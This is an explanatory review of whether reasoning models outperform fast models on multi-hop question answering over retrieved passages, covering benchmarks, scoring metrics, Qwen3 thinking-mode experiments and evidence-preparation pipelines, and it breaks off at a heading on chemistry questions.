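# Do reasoning models beat fast models at multi-step question answering over retrieved evidence?

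## The models, the task and how answers are scored

Multi-step question answering over retrieved evidence means answering a question from supplied text when no single passage contains all the necessary information. *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a financial analyst who wants to know whether Google, Apple or Nvidia reported the largest profit margin in one quarter of 2023. The analyst has to find three reports, take a figure from each and compare the figures. Researchers call each such step a hop, usually one fact taken from one document, and call such questions multi-hop.

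Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers of systems for this task have been able to choose between two kinds of language model. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its final answer. A fast model is instruction-tuned and answers without a trained reasoning phase. Reasoning models are well ahead in mathematics and programming, where the model has to work out the answer. When the answer has to be based on retrieved text, most of it is already in that text, and the extra reasoning takes more time and money, so any advantage on this task has to be shown separately.

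The text reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching passages from a collection and giving them to the model with the question. In the standard set-up that Tang and Yang describe, software cuts the documents into chunks and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. The question becomes a vector too. The system picks the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it and passes them to the language model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LiR³AG*, write this last stage as

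Answer = LLM(question, passages; Θ)

where Θ is the model's stored knowledge, what it recalls from training as opposed to what it reads in the passages. So there are two places a fact can come from, and the finished answer does not show which one supplied it. A grounded answer is one whose claims the supplied text supports. A model can be right from memory while the passages in front of it support nothing of the kind.

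### How training makes a reasoning model

Both kinds of model start as a base model, a network that has learned to continue text. Developers make a fast model by fine-tuning the base model on instructions and good replies. For a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a very bare version of this, which produced a precursor called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A rule gives each attempt a reward r for a correct final answer in the required format, and the attempt's advantage is

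A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. The update makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning. Even so, the chains of reasoning grew over training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the model began to check and revise its steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

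DeepSeek drew those rewards from mathematics, code and logic, where a rule or a compiler can check the result. Answering from a set of passages is a different skill, and whether the habits carry over to it has to be tested. Some developers train for it directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists RAG among the tasks in the models' last training stage, with rewards for accurate answers that fit the context.

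### Three contrasts that studies merge

"Reasoning beats no reasoning" can refer to three different experiments.

The loosest comparison is between two different models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They differ in size, training data and stored knowledge as well as in reasoning, and any of these could explain a gap in their scores. Comparing related models helps somewhat. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as its fast model V3, but their later training still differs.

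A tighter design uses one model and changes its thinking mode, a setting that turns the reasoning phase on or off. Qwen3 has this setting. Its developers first trained it to reason, then fine-tuned it on examples with and without reasoning. The effect of thinking mode depends heavily on the task. Its developers report in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* that the largest model scored 85.7 on the 2024 AIME with thinking on and 40.1 with it off, but 92.7 and 89.2 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

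Qwen3 with thinking off was still trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, so it is not strictly a fast model. Because that training may have helped both modes, a small difference between them on some task would show only that writing out the chain of reasoning at answer time adds little there.

Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, means asking any model to write out its steps before answering. The instruction can be as short as "Let's think step by step". Using it with a fast model shows how much writing out steps helps without any special training. The comparison is less clear because many fast models write out steps unless told to give only the answer, so a baseline run without the instruction may still include them.

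Studies turn thinking off in different ways, which may not be equivalent. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3's chat software inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, after which the model is trained to answer directly. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) instead forces a direct answer by filling the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about images, video and other media, compared the official off setting with a thinking prompt whose thought was cut to zero length. For some models, including Qwen3.8-27B, the cut version was 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video. A study that turns thinking off in a way that lowers accuracy can therefore overstate the benefit of thinking.

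### One question, three jobs

Here is an invented question with three invented passages.

Question: Where was the architect of Halvern Library born?

- Passage A: Halvern Library opened in 1931 to a design by Ines Tollan.
- Passage B: Ines Tollan was born in Skelby and ran an architecture practice in Port Arden for thirty years.
- Passage C: Halvern Town Hall stands beside the library. Its architect, Paul Destry, was born in Dunmarsh.

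Passages A and B are the gold passages, the ones known to contain the facts needed for the answer. Passage C is a distractor, a passage that looks relevant but does not support the answer.

The model has to plan by splitting the question into "Who designed Halvern Library?" and "Where was that person born?" and identifying that the second depends on the first. It also has to extract the evidence, "Ines Tollan" from A and "Skelby" from B, and combine the two facts into a grounded answer, Skelby.

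Each job can fail separately. A model that plans badly treats the question as a single lookup for an architect, Halvern and a birthplace. Passage C matches all three, so the model answers Dunmarsh. A model with a good plan can still misread passage B and extract Port Arden, where Tollan worked. A model that has both facts can still combine them badly, for example by stopping one hop early and answering "Ines Tollan". It can also answer Skelby, which is correct, but add that Tollan modelled the library on the town hall, which no passage supports.

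Researchers often can't tell from the final answer alone which job went wrong. A model might answer "Dunmarsh" because it had no plan, or because it had a sound plan but read the passages carelessly. To find out, researchers have to read the model's reasoning or alter the passages and see whether the answer changes.

The distractor, passage C, matters because without it Skelby would be the only birthplace in the text, and a model could answer correctly without identifying the library's designer.

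### The main datasets

Four general datasets are in wide use.

- HotpotQA: Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, showed crowd workers paragraphs from different Wikipedia articles and collected about 113,000 questions meant to need more than one of them. In the "distractor" setting a model gets the 2 gold passages shuffled among 8 distractors.
- 2WikiMultihopQA: Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia and its structured companion Wikidata. Each question comes with 10 passages and the chain of facts that leads to its answer.
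- MuSiQue: Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Each comes with 20 paragraphs, among them hard distractors, as *ConRAG* (2026) notes.
- MultiHop-RAG: Tang and Yang had GPT-4 write 2,556 questions over 609 news articles from late 2023. Most need two to four pieces of evidence, and about 12% have no answer in the collection, so that the right response is to say so.

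More specialised sets exist too, among them a chemistry dataset and benchmarks of open-web search.

Some questions that look multi-hop can be answered in one hop. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 HotpotQA questions and judged that 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues give an argument for why this matters. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently. If it works through every hop, it answers a k-hop question correctly with probability at most p^k, so a model that is 90% reliable per hop gets at most 81% of two-hop questions right and 66% of four-hop questions. A model that skips to the last hop and guesses from its wording succeeds with some probability r, which does not shrink as hops are added. Whenever r exceeds p^k, skipping scores higher than working through every hop.

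Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to keep r low. They trained question-answering models as filters and discarded pairs whose second question a model could answer with the linking name blanked out. They also screened for questions that a model could answer without a passage.

That last filter dates from 2021, and models now retain far more facts. Wikipedia is commonly used as training data, and HotpotQA's text comes from an October 2017 copy, so a current model's training data may well have included the facts needed for both hops. Remembered facts can also lead a model to an answer that is scored as wrong. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which team a certain tournament's most valuable player plays for. The reference answer is the Sacramento Kings, but the player, Buddy Hield, has since left that team.

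Chen and colleagues ran a useful check. They put the questions to Qwen3 models with no passages at all, then again with retrieved ones. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model with thinking on, as the percentage of answers identical to the reference:

| Dataset | No passages | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 38.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 39.4 | 57.9 |
| MuSiQue | 8.6 | 27.1 |
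| MultiHop-RAG | 60.8 | 64.2 |

On the first two datasets, the model reached about two thirds of its score without reading anything. On MuSiQue that share was much smaller. The MultiHop-RAG score without reading is surprisingly high, because Tang and Yang chose late-2023 news precisely so that it would not be in the training data of models of the time. The answer format is one likely reason. Comparison and time-order questions make up 56% of the set, and their answers are typically "yes", "no", "before" or "after", so guesses often succeed. A model also scores on the unanswerable questions by saying it lacks information. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its training data may include the news. The scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

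Thinking helps a model recall facts from its training. Without passages, turning thinking on raised the same model's score from 17.6 to 25.4 on HotpotQA and from 3.2 to 8.6 on MuSiQue. So when a study finds that thinking helps on Wikipedia questions, some of the gain may come from better recall rather than better reading. The obvious way to control for this is to also test the model without passages.

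### Exact match, F1 and model graders

The two usual scores for short answers go back to *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions about single passages. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the answer is then identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

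F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Where a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. Suppose the reference is "Johann Sebastian Bach":

| Answer | Exact match | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johann Sebastian Bach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sebastian Bach | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Bach | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Johann Christian Bach | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The composer of the Mass in B minor was Johann Sebastian Bach. | 0 | 3/10 | 1 | 0.46 |

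The full sentence is correct, but it scores zero on exact match and less than half on F1. "Johann Christian Bach" is wrong, since he is the composer's son, but it gets a higher F1 score. Human answers on SQuAD's test set reached only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because people disagreed about inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Lists of accepted aliases reduce the problem. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, scores MuSiQue answers against the dataset's official aliases.

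Neither score accounts for evidence, so Yang and colleagues added a joint score to HotpotQA that also requires a system to name the sentences that support its answer. They multiply answer precision by sentence precision, do the same for recall, and compute F1 from the two products. Their 2018 system scored 59.0 on answers alone and 41.4 jointly.

The other option is to have a language model grade the answers. The grader gets the question, the reference and the answer, and judges whether the answer is right. The Qwen3 developers use such a grader in training, with the stated aim of accepting good answers that a rigid rule would reject. It would accept the Bach sentence and reject the answer naming the son.

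Graders tend to favour longer replies. To limit this bias when they used a model to choose the more helpful of two replies, DeepSeek's developers kept the preferred and rejected replies at comparable lengths across the dataset. They also had the model judge each pair four times with the order randomised. That model was judging helpfulness without a reference answer. Length is less likely to sway a grader that checks a name against a reference, but a long reply can still mention several candidates, and a lenient grader may give credit because the right one is among them.

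Scores that depend on answer length can distort a comparison of reasoning and fast models, because the two may differ in how long their final answers are. A reasoning model can do its working in the chain of thought and then reply "Skelby", while a fast model may put its working into the reply. Exact match and F1 then favour the reasoning model even if both are right equally often, whereas a grader that scores long replies higher would favour the fast model. In *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, a review of systems that combine reasoning with search, Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026) warn against treating exact match, F1 and grader scores as interchangeable measures of an effect.

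### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The base model is the first thing to choose, for the reasons above, and a single model with a thinking switch allows the cleanest comparison. The two modes may still need different settings. The Qwen3 developers use a sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of word choice) of 0.6 with thinking on and 0.7 with it off, and they change other settings too. Identical settings could handicap one mode, so it is better to use the recommended settings for each, report them, and repeat the runs.

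Both models should receive the same passages in the same order. Researchers can easily ensure this by retrieving once and giving both models the result. This is impossible with iterative retrieval, where a model searches in rounds and bases each query on what earlier rounds found. The two models will then write different queries and read different texts, so the score measures searching and reading together.

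Both models also need the same scoring and the same instruction about answer format, such as "give only the name". A grader should see the final answer without the reasoning chain, because otherwise it will be comparing a page of text with a one-line answer.

The token budget does the most damage when researchers neglect it. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems under a fixed cap on total output. At 512 tokens it solved 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. The reasoning was fine when it finished: 37.4% of the chains ended within the cap, and 99.0% of those were correct. The cap cut off the rest, which were correct only 31.8% of the time. The overall figure follows directly:

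0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The modes scored equally only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. That cap comes from mathematics tasks and will differ for retrieval, but the same arithmetic applies to any task where a cap can cut off the chain of reasoning.

A token cap can change how large the benefit of thinking appears. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark built on a cooperative bomb-defusal game, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Removing the cap is not always practical. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of two small Qwen models sometimes never stopped reasoning. Without a cap, this brought their benchmark scores close to zero, and the evaluators settled on a limit of 32,000 tokens. Poudel and colleagues recommend either matching budgets or reporting accuracy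 against cost across a range of budgets. The range is more informative for comparing thinking modes, because a single matched budget can favour either side depending on its size.

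## One model with thinking switched on and off

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct on/off comparison on this task. They took Qwen3 at three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), retrieved passages for questions from the four general datasets, and had each model answer with thinking on and with thinking off. For the off runs they used Qwen3's own switch, an instruction in the prompt, which avoids the losses that improvised ways of suppressing thought can cause. These are the F1 scores, thinking off → on:

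| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.403 → 0.445 | 0.489 → 0.604 | 0.611 → 0.613 | 0.239 → 0.379 |
| 14B | 0.441 → 0.457 | 0.537 → 0.603 | 0.637 → 0.615 | 0.277 → 0.350 |
| 32B | 0.452 → 0.501 | 0.503 → 0.634 | 0.668 → 0.654 | 0.316 → 0.410 |

Thinking raised F1 in ten of the twelve comparisons. The gains were 6.6 to 14.0 points (a point is 0.01) on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and 1.6 to 4.9 points on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, the 8B model with thinking on scored higher than the 32B model with thinking off, so turning thinking on raised the 8B model's F1 more than quadrupling the parameters did. The gains show no clear trend with model size, since the 14B model gained least on all three of these datasets.

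Chen and colleagues give one score per setting, without error ranges, and their samples were probably modest. Of the 52 exact-match scores in their main table, 46 have an even third decimal digit, as they would if each dataset had 500 questions and each question counted for 0.002. The six exceptions are all thinking runs, perhaps because a few questions got no usable answer and were left out of the count. With 500 questions, the 32B model's rise in exact match on MuSiQue, from 0.182 to 0.271, is about 45 questions, too many to attribute to chance. The HotpotQA results are much less secure, because the 32B model's rise there is 17 questions and the 14B model's is only 7.

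### The MultiHop-RAG exception

On MultiHop-RAG, thinking made almost no difference to the 8B model and lowered F1 by 2.2 points for the 14B model and 1.4 for the 32B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this dataset's passages are already structured for multi-hop reasoning, so further reasoning only adds verbosity or "overthinking" and leads the model away from the direct answer.

Chen and colleagues' own results fit poorly with the idea that the passages arrive in a helpful structure. If they did, restructuring them should gain little, yet filtering and reordering them raised the fast 8B model's F1 on this dataset from 0.611 to 0.673. The passages are also chunks of ordinary news articles, and a standard retriever ranks them by similarity to the question, not by the order in which the reasoning needs them.

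Longer answers are also unlikely to have caused the drop, because they should lower exact match much more than F1. At 32B, exact match fell by 1.6 points and F1 by 1.4, so the model mostly gave different answers rather than longer ones.

Overthinking in the narrower sense, where a long chain of reasoning ends in a wrong answer to an easy question, is still possible. Another possible explanation is that the scoring favors guessing. If the retriever misses an article needed for one of the many comparison or time-order questions, a model that guesses "yes" or "before" will be right fairly often. A model that works through the passages may reply that the information is insufficient, which is better grounded but scores zero. Retrieval did miss useful evidence, since doubling the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 10 raised the F1 of Chen and colleagues' filtering system from 0.673 to 0.707.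 A breakdown by question type would test this explanation, but they don't give one.

The drops may also be due to chance. If the sample was 500 questions, the 32B model answered 8 fewer correctly and the 14B model 15 fewer. The safest reading is that thinking has little or no effect on accuracy on MultiHop-RAG.

### Better reading or better recall?

Thinking also helps Qwen3 recall facts from training, so some of the gains above could have nothing to do with the passages. Chen and colleagues' runs without passages give a rough check. Here is the gain in F1 points from turning thinking on, first without passages and then with them:

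| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.6 / 11.5 | 3.4 / 14.0 |
| 14B | 8.0 / 1.6 | 12.8 / 6.6 | 10.3 / 7.3 |
| 32B | 11.2 / 4.9 | 1.0 / 13.1 | 5.5 / 9.4 |

Thinking raised the 8B model's scores on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue by about 3 points without passages and by more than 11 with them. Better recall from memory can't account for most of the gain with passages, so the model must have made better use of the text. The same is true of the 32B model on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, the two larger models gained more without passages than with them, so better recall could explain their whole gain with passages. It could also explain the 14B model's gains on every dataset.

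One figure shouldn't be subtracted from the other, because a model gets credit only once for a fact it both remembers and reads. Part of the recall gain therefore disappears when the passages contain the answer. The check can rule out recall as the full explanation, as it does for the 8B model, but it can't prove that recall was responsible.

Chen and colleagues also looked at what Qwen3 wrote while thinking. They collected its reasoning on 500 HotpotQA questions with retrieved passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the traces into two types that they had defined after a first look:

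- In 58.8% of traces, the model reasoned directly from the retrieved passages. For example, it read that *Manson* and *500 Years Later* are both documentaries and answered at once.
- In 39.0%, the model compared the passages with its stored knowledge and used that knowledge to fill gaps or settle conflicts. This usually happened when the passages were irrelevant. The model would note that the text "doesn't mention" something, then bring in what it remembered, often at length.

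GPT-4o-mini labeled the remaining 2.2% ambiguous. The 39.0% fits the HotpotQA column above, where recall could explain much of the gain. It doesn't necessarily apply to MuSiQue, where Qwen3 can answer far fewer questions from memory. Chen and colleagues don't report how often each type of trace ended in a correct answer, so the labels don't show which habit helped. The labels also cover only what the model wrote, and it may have used knowledge that it didn't state.

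A model can't answer from memory if the questions are about something it never learned. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) used The Dark Eye, a German tabletop role-playing game whose fictional world is described in decades of sourcebooks. They mainly studied the language in which a model reasons, but they also ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning disabled. Without retrieval, this model averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had almost nothing to recall.

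The researchers wrote 30 multi-hop questions by hand, and three experts on the game rated the answers without knowing which setting had produced them. The average rating was 2.778 with reasoning disabled and 3.011 with unrestricted reasoning, which the model does in English. All three experts gave higher average ratings to the answers produced with unrestricted reasoning. When the researchers forced the model to reason in French about the German text, the average was again 2.778.

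This agrees with the MuSiQue result, but it comes from only 30 questions. With thinking off, the experts' averages ranged from 2.57 to 2.90, a wider range than the gap between the two modes. Hauck and colleagues call the multi-hop figures supplementary. The model also ran its own searches, so the two modes may have read different passages.

### Planning, extracting or combining?

None of these scores separates the three jobs. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, come closer to doing so. They have a model write out its solution to a MuSiQue question as a graph. Each node holds a sub-question, its answer and the passages that support the answer. An arrow from one node to another means that the second sub-question depends on the first one's answer. Liu and colleagues then vary how much of the graph they supply. With the question about the architect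 of Halvern Library, the three settings would look like this:

- **Setting A:** The model receives "Who designed Halvern Library?" and "Where was that person born?", with both answers and the supporting passages filled in. It only has to draw the arrows.
- **Setting B:** The model receives the two sub-questions. It has to find the answers and the supporting passages, with distractors in the mix, and draw the arrows.
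- **Setting C:** The model receives only the original question and the passages, and builds the whole graph.

They ran Qwen3-32B in both modes on the 2,417 questions of MuSiQue's development set:

| Score | Setting | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows (F1) | A | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Answers to sub-questions (F1) | B | 0.419 | 0.579 |
| Choice of supporting passages (F1) | B | 0.795 | 0.821 |
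| Sub-questions that match the reference plan (F1) | C | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| Share of reference dependencies recovered | C | 0.705 | 0.745 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the first row that the 0.7-point improvement is too small to justify the extra computation. But this row is poor evidence about question answering. In Setting A, the model answers no questions and barely needs to read, because the text it is given already contains every answer. It also had only 1.5 points left to gain, and thinking gained nearly half of that. The same model gained much more on question answering in the same study.

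The biggest gain, 16 points, is in the answers to sub-questions, which is the extraction job, but it is probably inflated. On this measure, Qwen3 drops from 0.504 at 8B to 0.419 at 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (0.468) trails Llama-3.1-70B (0.625), a much older open model from Meta. The stronger models probably score lower because they phrase their answers more fully, which reduces word overlap, and not because they are worse at looking up single facts. The Setting B prompt doesn't ask for short answers, so thinking may have raised the score partly by making the answers shorter.

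Two other measures from Setting B are less sensitive to wording. The choice of supporting passages, which doesn't depend on wording at all, improved by 2.6 points. The share of graphs in which every part matched the reference rose from 32.8% to 36.7%. Thinking seems to help Qwen3-32B extract evidence, but by less than 16 points.

With thinking on, planning improved by about 4 points on average in Setting C, but one type of error became more common. The number of graphs whose steps were plausible but wrongly connected fell from 471 to 305, and the number with too many steps fell from 206 to 106. The number with too few steps rose from 373 to 501. Some of those shorter plans may be fine, because a model can fold two hops into one step and still get both right. Others will make the familiar mistake of skipping a hop.

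The model rarely failed only at combining the facts. In Setting B, Liu and colleagues counted just 12 graphs with thinking off, and 8 with thinking on, where the intermediate content was acceptable but the final answer was wrong. However, MuSiQue questions form chains in which the answer to the last hop is also the final answer, so a model that has every sub-answer has almost nothing left to combine. Questions that compare two figures, as in the Google, Apple and Nvidia example, would be a harder test.

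Liu and colleagues ran both modes at temperature 0, although the Qwen3 developers recommend 0.6 for thinking, and this may have lowered its scores. They also excluded output that their software couldn't read, which may have favoured thinking because it produced more of this output (63 graphs against 23 in Setting C). They tested more recent models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only in one mode each. Qwen3, released in 2025, is therefore the only family in these studies with scores for both modes.

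### Sorting the evidence for a fast model

If thinking helps by picking out the right passages and putting them in order, another component could do that work and hand the result to a fast model. Chen and colleagues built such a system, LiR³AG, which works in four steps:

1. A retriever fetches passages, as in plain RAG.
2. A fast model checks each passage against the question, drops the irrelevant ones and puts the rest in the order in which the reasoning needs them.
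3. A fast model writes the result into a template of the form "Step 1: …, Step 2: …".
4. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, reads the steps and answers.

For the Halvern question, the second step should discard passage C, which gives a misleading birthplace, and put passage A before passage B. The last model then needs to do little more than read off the answer, "Skelby".

Chen and colleagues report that this lets an 8B fast model surpass a 32B reasoning model. On their main results that is true for all four datasets: F1 was 0.521 against 0.501 on HotpotQA, 0.653 against 0.634 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.673 against 0.654 on MultiHop-RAG and 0.464 against 0.410 on MuSiQue. But in those runs GPT-4o-mini carried out the second and third steps. Chen and colleagues also tried Qwen3 models in that role on two of the datasets:

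| Set-up | MultiHop-RAG F1 | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, plain RAG | 0.611 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on, plain RAG | 0.613 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on, plain RAG | 0.654 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-8B answers, Qwen3-8B prepares | 0.634 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-8B answers, Qwen3-32B prepares | 0.635 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8B answers, GPT-4o-mini prepares | 0.673 | 0.464 |

When Qwen3-8B prepares its own evidence, it scores 0.344 on MuSiQue, below the 0.379 it gets with thinking switched on instead, and well below the 32B reasoning model. When Qwen3-32B prepares the evidence, the score is 0.371, still below that of the thinking 8B model. The claim that "an 8B fast model beats a 32B reasoning model" is therefore misleading, because the result depends on a second model, GPT-4o-mini, preparing the evidence.

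GPT-4o-mini also seems to do more than sort. When Chen and colleagues removed the retriever and kept the other steps, the system still scored 0.293 on MuSiQue. The fast 8B model scored 0.109 with no passages and only 0.239 with them. The extra facts presumably came from GPT-4o-mini's stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4o-mini does when it answers the questions itself from the same passages, so it's unclear whether the 8B model did anything beyond copying an answer that was already in the steps.

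They did remove the other two components one at a time. Without the filtering and ordering, MuSiQue F1 dropped to 0.233, and without the written steps to 0.238. Both are about the level of plain RAG, so on this dataset neither component was worth anything without the other. (Chen and colleagues write that the retriever matters most on MuSiQue. In their table, removing it does the least damage of the three.)

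The run with Qwen3-8B in both roles had weaker results, but it is more informative here because it involves no outside model. Preparing the evidence raised the fast model's score on MuSiQue from 0.239 to 0.344, a gain three quarters as large as the one from thinking. Much of the benefit of thinking may therefore come from selecting and ordering passages before answering, which a fast model can also do when a system makes it a separate step. On MultiHop-RAG, where thinking added nothing, the same procedure added 2.3 points.

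### Questions that need only one passage

Hauck and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 585 questions about The Dark Eye that each needed only one passage, so there was little to plan and nothing to combine. The model did best with reasoning disabled. A larger Qwen3 model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.903 without reasoning and 3.718 with unrestricted reasoning. Answers without reasoning scored higher on 185 questions, lower on 127 and the same on 273. The difference was narrowly statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.04).

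Hauck and colleagues' first explanation is that reasoning about such easy questions mostly adds noise and can pull in irrelevant content. Their second is that the grader is biased toward short answers, and they have good evidence for it. Answers rated 5 averaged 63 words, while low-rated answers averaged up to 113. Disabling reasoning produced the shortest answers of any setting, at 64 words. The grader was instructed to give a 1 to any answer that appeared to contradict the reference, and a longer answer has more places where it might appear to do so. In one case, the model named the right species of dragon and quoted the sentence that proved it, but the grader gave the answer a 1, while a human gave it a 4.

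The distribution of ratings fits this second explanation. Without reasoning, the model earned 57 more 5s but 37 fewer 4s. If 4s and 5s both count as good answers, the gap shrinks to 66.0% without reasoning against 62.6% with it. Much of the apparent advantage therefore lies between very good and perfect ratings, where a grading bias toward short answers would matter most. When one of the researchers rated 50 answers by hand, the grader's ratings matched exactly on 66% and were within one point on 90%. That level of agreement is adequate for measuring large differences, but shaky for a difference of less than 0.2. So the study gives decent evidence that reasoning is unnecessary for single-passage questions, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

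An experiment with a different design appears to contradict even that. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) aimed to compare reasoning and fast models that differ only in the form of their training answers. They had one teacher, the largest Qwen3 model, answer the same prompts with thinking on and with thinking off, which produced 1.6 million pairs of answers. They took base models from the older Qwen2.5 family, at five sizes from 0.5B to 14B, and trained one copy of each on the reasoning answers and another on the direct ones. This avoids a weakness of comparing one model with thinking switched on and off, because the fast copy was never trained to reason.

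They tested the students on twelve benchmarks. For students trained on general prompts, the results by task type were:

| Task type | Benchmarks | Effect of reasoning answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | WinoGrande, OpenBookQA, part of MMLU | Small or inconsistent; the smallest fast students stay competitive |
| General, open-ended | SQuAD, CoQA, IFEval | A 3B reasoning student matches or comes close to a 14B fast student |
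| Maths, multiple choice | AQuA-RAT, parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro | As for general open-ended tasks |
| Maths, open-ended | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME | As above, and the strongest case for more reasoning data |

The maths rows fit earlier research. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers on step-by-step prompting and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found strong benefits mainly in maths and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, step-by-step prompting made almost no difference unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

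The general open-ended row is the relevant one for retrieved text. In SQuAD and CoQA, the model receives a passage and has to select the words that answer a question, and CoQA's questions form a conversation. The third benchmark, IFEval, tests whether a model follows formal instructions, such as a word limit, so the gain for the whole group can't be treated as a gain in reading. But Diabolocom, the company where Boizard works, lists SQuAD among the tasks that improved most in its summary of the study, so at least some of the gain was on questions with supplied text.

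Differences in grading and baselines could explain why this result differs from the German one. The grader in Boizard and colleagues' study extracts the final result from the end of each answer and checks whether it means the same as the reference, so long answers are less likely to be marked down for their length. Their fast students are also a weaker baseline than the German study's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with thinking off. Qwen3's developers trained that model to imitate larger Qwen3 models in both thinking modes, so it has learned to reason even when it answers directly. If that training improved its direct answers, switching thinking on will show a smaller benefit than comparing separately trained models. It can then be true both that training a small model on reasoning helps it read and that, once a model has had such training, writing out the reasoning adds little on an easy passage.

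The experiment applies only partly to multi-step questions. Neither SQuAD nor CoQA requires a model to link facts from separate documents or reject distractors, the tasks where Chen and colleagues' MuSiQue results suggest thinking helps most. The students also learned to reason by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. The comparison between students of equal size doesn't adjust for computation, and a reasoning student used about seven times as much for each open-ended answer.

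Boizard and colleagues also trained some students on maths prompts alone. On maths benchmarks, reasoning answers beat direct ones from about 1.5B parameters upwards. On the general open-ended benchmarks, where the task was to answer from a passage or follow an instruction, they did so only at 14B, so learning to reason about maths gave the smaller students no advantage there.

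## Experiments that supply perfect evidence

When a system gets a multi-step question wrong, either the retriever missed a passage or the model misused the passages it had. Researchers can rule out the first cause by skipping retrieval and giving the model the gold passages and nothing else. If F stands for "the retriever found every needed passage", then

accuracy = P(F) × P(right | F) + P(not F) × P(right | not F)

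Supplying the gold passages sets P(F) to 1. Any remaining errors come from how the model uses the evidence, or from faults in the questions or the grading. In the Halvern Library example, the model would get passages A and B but not the misleading passage C.

Errors of this kind are common in ordinary systems too. *PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) examined 181 MuSiQue questions that its retrieval system had answered wrongly, and in about 53% of them the system had found all the evidence. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) counted failures hop by hop on three datasets. In nearly half of the failures, the model had the right passage but didn't extract the fact from it, and none of the retrieval improvements the paper tested fixed those cases.

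Accuracy with perfect evidence depends heavily on the text. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu et al., 2025) tested seven models on questions about novels, giving them the excerpts on which the questions were based. All seven averaged above 90%, including the reasoning model o1 and the fast models GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. That leaves little room for reasoning to help. On a set of chemistry questions, Llama 3.3 70B gets only 53.5% with perfect evidence, so chemistry is a better place to look for a difference between reasoning and fast models.

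### Eleven models on chemistry questions

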